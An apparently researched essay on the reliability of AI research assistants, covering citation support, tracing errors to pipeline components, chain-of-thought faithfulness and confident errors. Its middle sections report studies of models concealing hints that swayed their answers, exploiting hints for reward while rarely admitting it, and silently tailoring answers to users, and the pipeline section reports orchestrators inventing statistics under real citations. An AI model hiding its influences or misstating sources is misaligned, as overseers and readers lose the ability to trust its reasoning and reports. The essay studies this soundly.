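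The judge is hard to assess. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they do not name the judge model or report how often its decisions matched the reviewers'. People also sometimes disagree about whether a cited source supports a claim. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), three annotators reached 78.2% agreement on this question. A slightly stricter or more lenient judge could move every model's score by several points.

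It is also unclear how much of each page the judge read when checking support. For the topic check, the program cut pages off after 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the support check, but its published algorithm passes the same page content to both. If the limit applied to both, any fact past the cutoff would count as missing.

The way the program matches sentences to links probably also lowers the scores. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. Suppose a report reads "The Velmar Bridge is a local landmark. It opened in 1931. Greta Holm designed it", followed by a link to the archive page. The program counts three claims and the page supports only the last two, so the score is 67%, although the first sentence hardly needs a source. The rule is reasonable for factual sentences,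 because a reader has no other link to check them against, but it would be fairer to remove sentences that need no citation before applying it.

A claim that depends on two sources, such as the comparison of the bridge's date with the town hall's, scores worse. Unlike ALCE's judge, this one checks a claim against only one cited page at a time, so it can mark such a claim unsupported twice, once for each page, even when both citations are correct.

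Each model probably answered only 30 of the 130 questions. All the success rates in the paper are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, and these rates would not be possible with 130 answers.

These weaknesses affect the exact percentages and the ranking more than the general finding. Fan and colleagues used different questions and a judge whose judgments they had compared with people's, and they got similar results for the same two models with search. On their research questions, sources supported the content of about 48% of GPT-5.2's claims and 70% of Claude Opus 4.5's, compared with 59% and 77% in the test by Onweller and colleagues.

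### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also found that support fell as they raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that two models could make before writing.

| Tool calls allowed | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
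| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and led to a page on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to track which source each fact came from.

That is plausible, but the scoring could also cause part of the decline. A model that has read more pages can write more claims that draw on several of them, and the judge tends to fail such claims even when the citations are correct. The model may also write longer passages between links. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare claims of the same kind at each limit and let the judge read the cited pages together.

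The size of the decline is uncertain too. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% depends heavily on the first and last rows, and its score dropped by less than nine points between 10 and 100 calls. The paper does not give the number of questions or claims in this test, but judging by the percentages, the samples may have been small. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls matches 11 supported claims out of 14, and Claude's 61.2% at 50 calls matches 30 out of 49. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if these counts are right, some rows may be based on only one or a few reports.

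Showing a model more of each source has a different effect from giving it more sources. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model with 4 billion parameters write cited briefs on 63 research topics. When only the excerpt length changed, from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%, so some unsupported claims arise because the model has seen too little of the page it cites. Replacing the search results with papers that experts had cited on the same topic raised the share from 37% to the same 58%.

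With its own search, the model cited only about 40% of the papers on the experts' lists, however long the excerpts were. Chaganti multiplies this share by the share of supported claims to get a combined score, which rose only from 0.18 to 0.22 with longer excerpts. Repairing a brief after writing it did not raise the combined score. Whether the program dropped weak claims, rewrote them or gave them new citations, it lost about as much coverage of the listed papers as it gained in support.

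These results come from one small model and excerpts of at most 1,500 characters, so they do not show how well a large model handles hundreds of full pages. They are consistent with Onweller and colleagues' advice that research systems should aim to understand each source better before adding more.

### Tracing an error to the component that made it

A low support score indicates that a system needs repair, but doesn't identify which part is at fault. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three leading open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several components, most of them calls to a language model with their own instructions. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and a coordinating model, called the orchestrator,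 assembles the final report. The system can lose a fact or its source whenever one component passes its work to another.

Hirsch and colleagues test each component only against the input it received. If the searcher misreads a page and the researcher repeats the mistake faithfully, the mistake does not count against the researcher. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four types of error, shown here with the bridge example.

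| Error type | What the component does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Writes something its input does not support | The notes do not mention the cost, but the report claims that the bridge cost less than planned |
| Uncited input reliance | Relies on input that has no citation | A note without a source mentions a ferry, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | Leaves out the citation that came with its input | The note on Greta Holm cites the archive page, but the report names her without a source |
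| Insufficient citations | Keeps only some of the citations a claim needs | The report compares the bridge's date with the town hall's but cites only the bridge's page |

The sample contained up to ten sentences per component for each of 20 research questions, excluding sentences that needed no citation. For text copied from a page, the judge checked only whether taking it out of context had changed its meaning.

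| Share of sampled outputs with an error | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that worked on a single document made the fewest errors. Each summary in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit covers one page, while a summary in AI-Q covers all the pages a query returned and had an error rate of 62.0%. The model also matters. TrajectoryKit's one-page summaries contained far more errors than MS-Agent's, and TrajectoryKit runs every component on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b.

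To find the source of errors that reached the reader, Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards from the final report:

1. They identified each sentence that needed a citation but lacked one that supported it.
2. They compared the sentence with the orchestrator's input. If the orchestrator had made one of the four errors, they attributed the problem to it and stopped.
3. Otherwise they moved to the component that had supplied the information and repeated the test, until they found an error or reached an original web page.

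The orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's, and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the source documents. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was only 7.1%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, yet the two systems scored similarly on a general measure of report quality.

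The order of the search inflates the orchestrator's share of the blame. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator and misses the researcher's original error. This may help explain why AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences but was blamed for only 14.8% of final errors. Another reason is that much of what the researcher writes never appears in the report.

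The results nevertheless suggested two simple repairs for AI-Q, which Hirsch and colleagues tested on 50 questions. Because copied extracts were far more reliable than the researcher's notes, they gave the orchestrator the extracts instead. Separately, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions against using information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
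|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without a clear loss of quality. The gains are promising but not certain, because the standard errors of the recall scores are three to four points. After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of final errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%, so the next repair should probably include the researcher.

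Tracing of this kind is a form of accountability because it lets someone find which step caused an error. Nvidia's developers can do little with a recall score of 64.5% alone, but if they know the orchestrator dropped a citation it had received, they can change its instructions and measure whether the change worked.

The automatic classifications still need checking. When people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic method's labels matched theirs on the error type in 76% of cases and on which input a sentence came from in 75% of the relevant cases. A developer could rely on the pattern across hundreds of sentences but should read the trace before attributing any single error to a component.

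The method also depends on a complete log, including the web pages as they were when the system read them. Onweller and colleagues had to fetch the pages again, so a citation could look bad only because its page had changed or moved. Hirsch and colleagues could use the saved copies because the three systems are open. Someone who finds an unsupported claim in a report from a closed commercial service usually has only the report and its links, so they cannot tell whether the error came from the search, the notes or the final writing.

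## What a reader can learn from the written reasoning

Many systems show or save the reasoning and critiques that a model writes before its final answer. A reader might take this text as an explanation of why the model gave the answer or as a justification for accepting it, and a sentence can be a good explanation without being a good justification, or the reverse.

Suppose a user asks who designed the Velmar Bridge and adds that a guidebook credits Anton Reuss. The model writes that slender arches are typical of Reuss, then names him. If it would have given another name without the user's remark, the sentence about arches is a false explanation of its answer. "The guidebook names Reuss, so I will too" would be a true explanation but a poor justification. A post-rationalised citation justifies an answer without explaining how the model reached it, since the archive page supports the year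 1931 even if the model wrote the year from memory.

*From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from legal theory, which separates how someone arrives at an answer from how they defend it. Some parts of a trace can show how the model arrived at its answer, and others can show how the answer is defended.

| Part of the trace | As an explanation | As a justification |
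|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved passages | Shows what the model had to work with, but not what mattered | Good, if a passage supports the claim |
| Written reasoning or critique | Uncertain, because the model may leave out what changed its answer | Only as good as the steps a reader can check |
| Output of a calculator or test run | Shows what the program returned to the model | Strong for whatever the program tests |
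| Decision by a controller with fixed rules | Reliable for that decision | None |

The written reasoning is the hardest part to interpret because it can affect the answer that follows but may not record everything that influenced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. Some models also recompute a result after a false step without saying so, so their answer doesn't follow from the written steps.

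### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They gave models prompts with a bias, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that the bias changed the models' answers. The models did not mention the bias in their reasoning and wrote plausible arguments for the options it favoured.

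In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that the reasoning is complete. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

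Reasoning models may still describe what influenced their answers more often than earlier models do. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young repeated the Anthropic design on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place and rarely changed an answer.

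| Hint | Answers changed to the hinted option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

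The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. The models disclosed social influences least often, and users routinely introduce these by mentioning an expert or an earlier answer.

The lowest figure may be partly an artefact. Each hint could have changed an answer in 5,976 cases, but the reminder of an earlier choice did so in only 11% of them. If any change to the prompt made models switch answers 10% of the time, about a third of those switches would land on the hinted option by chance. They would make up about 30% of the changes attributed to the reminder, and in those cases the model would have had no influence to report.

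DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double the Anthropic figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results also depend on the judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Under that method, Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%). These percentages therefore aren't fixed properties of a model, but in every version of the test, the reasoning left out some influences.

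Readers who see only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model that doesn't mention one may still describe its reasoning well on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions without hints. For example, a model might argue that a bridge is older than a town hall and, when asked the reverse question, that the town hall is older. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than other models, but still did so sometimes.

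### Influences that arrive through a search

The classic test ignores input from searches and other tools, which makes up much of what an evidence-bound system receives. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests clues about a user's preferences placed either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. Some clues stated the preference in a summary, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

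A separate model then judged whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the clue. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share of answers with unrecorded tailoring is

$$U = F \times (1 - V).$$

With *F* = 0.5, a fall in *V* from 0.7 to 0.2 raises *U* from 15% to 40%.

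All 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most seven points. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed that gap for seven models, but sometimes only because they disclosed clues in the user's message less often.

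Some of the unrecorded cases may be coincidences. Every preference had two sides, and the answers matched the user's side between 43% and 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from picking a side at random. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue. But if clues from tools had less effect, more of the matches with those clues would be coincidences, which would widen the measured gap.

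### Reasons written for a known answer

When a model critiques a draft, the draft is in its input, so it already has an answer when it writes its reasons. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that reasoning produced this way can defend an answer instead of deriving it. That reasoning might still be a good justification if the reasons are valid.

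*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a study at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this under favourable conditions, giving models a question with its correct answer and asking them to explain why the answer was correct. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets in which an answer depends on several facts. The researchers compared each step of the explanations with reference reasoning. The explanations often failed to match it, even for questions the model had answered correctly on its own. Common errors were omitted key facts, flawed reasoning and irrelevant additions.

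Supplying the supporting evidence substantially improved the explanations on HotpotQA, but the effect on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent. This may be partly because MuSiQue uses chains of up to four facts, and a model that has the facts must still connect them correctly. An explanation can differ from the reference and still be sound, because some questions have more than one valid route to the answer. Missing facts and faulty steps are clearer signs of a bad argument. A reader who knows that an answer is right therefore still has to check the reasons given for it.

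Qian and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving the answer first and then a structured defence of it, as lawyers and military officers do in their reports. On yes-or-no questions in law, medicine and finance, four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters got 83.9% right in this format, compared with 78.6% when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 80.9% when they gave only the answer.

Part of that advantage may come from formatting, like some of the apparent gains from self-reflection. When Qian and colleagues removed the instructions about presentation, accuracy on the finance questions fell to 35.1%, worse than a coin toss, probably because the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers. They also acknowledge that structure makes errors easier for a reviewer to find but may make wrong answers more convincing to everyone else.

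### Evidence that needs no trust in the model

If written reasoning doesn't reliably explain how a model reached its answer, a system could instead justify the answer in a way that doesn't depend on how the model reached it. Bowers and Ludäscher argue in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* that every answer should come with evidence that an expert or an independent program can check. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so the model can do the harder work without the reader having to trust it.

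In their example, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether *N* = 474,397,531 is prime. The model first wrote a one-line program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781 and answered yes. When the user remained sceptical, it produced a Pratt certificate, a short proof of primality. The certificate gives the prime factors of *N* − 1, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a number *a* = 46,305,020. The reader then checks that

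$$a^{N-1} \equiv 1 \pmod N \quad \text{and} \quad a^{(N-1)/p} \not\equiv 1 \pmod N \quad \text{for } p = 2, 3, 5, 251.$$

The first condition means that *a* to the power *N* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*, and the others mean that no smaller positive power does. The powers therefore leave *N* − 1 different remainders that share no factor with *N*, which is possible only if *N* is prime. Finally, the model wrote the proof in Lean, a language whose well-tested checker verifies every step. For a number this small, rerunning the one-line program would be almost as convincing. Certificates matter more for numbers with hundreds of digits, where trying every divisor is impossible.

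Most questions have no such certificate. Bowers and Ludäscher also had the model map the arguments in 164 pages of legal briefs from a United States Supreme Court case. The map has 40 arguments and 92 links between them. A reader can compare a quoted passage with the brief, but judging whether one argument answers another requires a lawyer.

The same example shows how easily a reader can end up trusting the model again. The model wrote a script to verify its own map, and the script reported that the order of the arguments was consistent with the filing dates. But the published script only reads the labels of the two briefs and prints a tick, without comparing the dates. A check is independent of the model only if someone else wrote it, or at least read it.

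For the Velmar Bridge, the nearest equivalent to a certificate is the sentence "built to the plans of Greta Holm" with its location in the archive. The reader doesn't need to know how the model found the sentence, but still has to decide whether to believe the archive.

Written reasoning can still help, even if it is incomplete. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. In Young's summary, they argue that reasoning can be useful without mirroring the model's computation, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters. A reader can also check an individual step, such as an equation or a statement about a source, whether or not that step produced the answer.

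The rates from the hint experiments help a reader judge how much reassurance to take from a clean trace, one that mentions no bad influence. Suppose a bad influence has changed 20 of 100 answers, and the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. If the model mentions 25% of the real ones, a reader can set aside 5 answers, but 15 of the remaining 95 are still affected, so the risk falls only from 20% to 16%. If it mentions 75%, 5 of the remaining 85 are affected, or 6%. An admission is useful at either rate, but a clean trace gives little reassurance unless the model usually reports its influences.

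Gema and colleagues tested this reply by asking two judge models to detect when an answer had followed a user's preference, with and without the reasoning. The reasoning helped the older judge, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the clue to that preference came from. It helped the stronger judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the clue was in the user's message, and added little in the cases where models were least open.

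### Whether readers check

Verifiable evidence protects a reader only if someone checks it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links from other people's questions.

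Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though moving the mouse over a number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less. Checking may lower trust, or sceptical people may check more. The trial doesn't show which, because participants chose when to check.

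The abstract states that even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results support a weaker conclusion. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, so some noticed the difference. When participants had checked a random link, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Most participants didn't check the links, but irrelevant citations seem to stop raising trust once a reader does.

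People also rarely check sources when a task requires them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 participants used a chatbot to research a short essay on a policy question and had to cite at least four sources. The researchers compared four ways of displaying sources, from a collapsed list to a sidebar beside the text. Participants saw about 26 citations each and opened a source between 1.2 and 4.5 times on average, depending on the display. Those who saw sources on cards that appeared under the mouse included an average of 5.4 citations in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times. The cards showed a short excerpt, so these participants had seen some of what they cited. The display had no significant effect on trust.

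Smaller and less controlled studies had similar results. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. A publishers' association launched that study, and publishers have an interest in the result.

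Checking can also be hard. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers look for information with language models. The researchers had trouble verifying answers when the sourcing was unclear or the answers departed from their sources.

Professional review doesn't reliably make up for this. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copy reference entries without checking them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The samples are small, but the respondents' work depends on references.

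In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG released *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after several organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. The organisations included the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, according to Constantin (2026) in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*.

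GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, examined the report's 45 citations. It found that only 5 pointed correctly to real sources, 28 combined real names with altered titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace, according to *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. One false claim was that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change bookings by itself. Sara was a mobile assistant from 2023 that had no access to bookings.

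GPTZero attributes the errors to AI, and it has a commercial interest in such findings. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) says more cautiously that the firm "apparently" used AI to find material. The organisations' denials don't depend on how the errors arose. Finding the errors didn't require special software either, since anyone who looked up the 45 references would have failed to find most of them. The report stayed public for about eight months, and InternetUA reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had already picked up some of its false claims.

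## Confident errors that both methods miss

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high certainty, as measured by its probabilities, its wording or its consistency across samples. Many systems use signs of doubt to decide when to revise an answer, search for evidence or abstain, so they may miss confident errors. Readers seldom open the sources, and a confident answer gives them little reason to look more closely.

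### Missing, wrong and unused knowledge

A model could name Anton Reuss as the designer of the Velmar Bridge for three reasons. Its training text may never have mentioned the designer, so it guesses a plausible name. The text may have repeated the tourist leaflet's mistake, so the model learned the wrong name. Or the model may know that Greta Holm designed the bridge, and name her when someone words the question differently, but still answer Reuss this time. A better prompt may bring out the right name in the third case, but only a source can supply it in the first or correct the mistake in the second.

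Even leading models sometimes answer a question wrongly when they can correctly state the facts needed to answer it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. Each question gave a biography that fits two scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and the models had to name the right scientist without web search. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these failures, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately.

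The same thing happens with everyday knowledge. If someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 questions about everyday constraints, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These rates include all wrong answers, not just confident ones.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, explain such errors as a competition between associations that a model learned in training. Applied to a question *q* about the bridge, their formula for the odds is

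$$\frac{P(\text{Holm} \mid q)}{P(\text{Reuss} \mid q)} \propto \frac{\pi(\text{Holm})}{\pi(\text{Reuss})} \times \frac{P(q \mid \text{Holm})}{P(q \mid \text{Reuss})}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two associations are in the training text, and the second compares how strongly the words of the question go with each. Suppose the association with Reuss is 50 times as common, while the words "Velmar Bridge" go with Holm three times as strongly. If nothing else matters, the odds of Holm to Reuss are 3 to 50, so the model gives the wrong name, Reuss, a probability of about 94%, even though it has learned the correct association with Holm.

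To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues trained three models further on facts about fictional people and varied how often one of the facts appeared. More exposure shifted every model towards the person that fact favoured, but the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

### Known answers that a model gets wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model had the right answer but was certain of a wrong one. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two sets of short factual questions.

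1. A model answers a question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The question counts as known only if the model consistently gives the reference answer.
2. The researchers ask again with a different introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test.
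3. If the model now gives a wrong answer, the researchers measure its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that token and the runner-up, and the spread of meanings across repeated samples.
4. An error counts as certain if it passes a threshold, which the researchers set where it best separates right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions passed the threshold to count as certain, depending on the model and the measure. For the basic Mistral model in the child version, that threshold was a probability of only 0.5, so some of its "certain" errors were close calls. But in the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9. These probabilities cover only the first token, and a model can assign a high probability to "Anton" without assigning one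 to the surname that follows.

Certain errors recurred across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets of certain errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. The overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.

A stronger objection is that the introductions provoked the errors. The Alice and Bob version describes Bob as the weaker student and has him give the answers, so a model could be imitating someone who gets things wrong. The successor study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), therefore added ordinary requests and instructions to be truthful. Models still got about 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong with these prompts. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction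 to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The format may explain some of these errors, because the knowledge test included three example questions and the later prompts included only one.

*HACK* combines knowledge and certainty into four kinds of error.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the right answer | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |
| The model has the right answer | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |

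An uninformed guess can be an invention or a falsehood that the model memorised, so this scheme doesn't separate missing knowledge from wrong knowledge.

The models were certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on known questions, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These confident errors are a small share of all answers. With ordinary requests, Mistral got about 5% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and was certain, by its probabilities, in about 18% of those cases, so it made confident errors on roughly 1% of the known questions. The same calculation gives almost 4% for Natural Questions, the other set.

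Six matching answers are only indirect evidence of knowledge, so the researchers checked the classification by steering. They added a pattern to the model's internal activity to bring it closer to the activity typical of right answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions classified as known, and 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the classification, but the 5% to 7% suggests that a model can fail six times on a question whose answer it knows.

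Common remedies worked badly on confident errors. In the first study, Simhi and colleagues tried three rules for abstaining when a model is unsure, and all three let through a notable share of wrong answers. *HACK* compared such rules with prompts, including an instruction to reflect on the answer, and with probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity). The prompts caught the fewest confident errors and the probes caught the most. Training a probe mainly on confident errors improved the result by only 1% to 5%.

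### Why grading rewards confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that training can also teach a model to hide its uncertainty, because most tests reward guessing. Suppose two models take a 100-question test that gives one point per right answer. Each can answer 70 questions correctly without guessing and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A abstains on those 30 and scores 70, while model B guesses and scores about 76. About 24 of model B's answers are wrong, and they read just like its right ones.

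The penalty they propose for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence target stated in the instructions. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 75% therefore requires a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2). Under that penalty, model A still scores 70, while model B drops to 4. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt such targets, since a few specialised tests of hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

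The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Even small models can refrain from guessing on such a test. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the very small LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

This account explains why a model states a doubtful answer plainly, but not why it would assign a high probability to a wrong answer. If the model gives Reuss a 94% probability, answering is still the better choice under a 9-point penalty, because the target is only 90%. Better grading should therefore reduce confident wording more than it reduces errors that the model's probabilities favour.

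### The argument from shared weights

The difficulty that confident errors pose for intrinsic self-correction can be set out as an argument:

1. A review changes an answer only if something flags the answer as doubtful.
2. Without outside information, the flag has to come from the same weights that wrote the draft.
3. In a confident error, those weights favour the wrong answer.
4. So nothing flags the error, and the review leaves it in place.

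A model can revise an answer without first flagging an error. In Li's mathematics experiment, Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected. A program can also make the model retry every answer, but if each sample has a 94% chance of naming Reuss, a vote among ten samples will almost always choose him.

By definition, a model checking its own answer uses the same weights that produced it, but those weights can give different verdicts depending on the text they process. Models reject some claims when they are presented as another speaker's but not when they are presented as the model's own. The probes in *HACK* can also distinguish many wrong answers from right ones using a model's internal activity, even when the text expresses no doubt. Using a probe requires access to that activity and a set of known errors, preferably from the same model, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot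 can't add one.

The way someone asks a question can affect whether a model's weights favour the wrong answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding information. About 62% of the errors disappeared in at least one variation, so the models could produce the right answer in most of these cases.

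This weakens the premise less than it seems to. Gemma answered a typical question of this kind correctly on only about five of 30 rewordings (17%), and Llama on about four (13%). The weights still produced wrong answers most of the time, and a system without the reference answer can't identify which of the 30 replies are correct.

Tong and colleagues offer one way to choose. Their program finds the word or phrase that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, removes it and queries the model again. In one example, the candidates are Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and then rules out Clapton, but the model still picks him. If the record label caused the mistake, removing it should lead the model to the right answer. When the original answer is correct, removing its strongest clue tends to leave the model undecided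 instead. On questions about scientists where the model had passed a test of the relevant facts, the method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 91% of the time. It needs two plausible candidates, and it can't help if the model never learned the right one.

The evidence supports the conclusion that most of the usual signals are weaker for confident errors, but not the stronger conclusion that nothing flags them.

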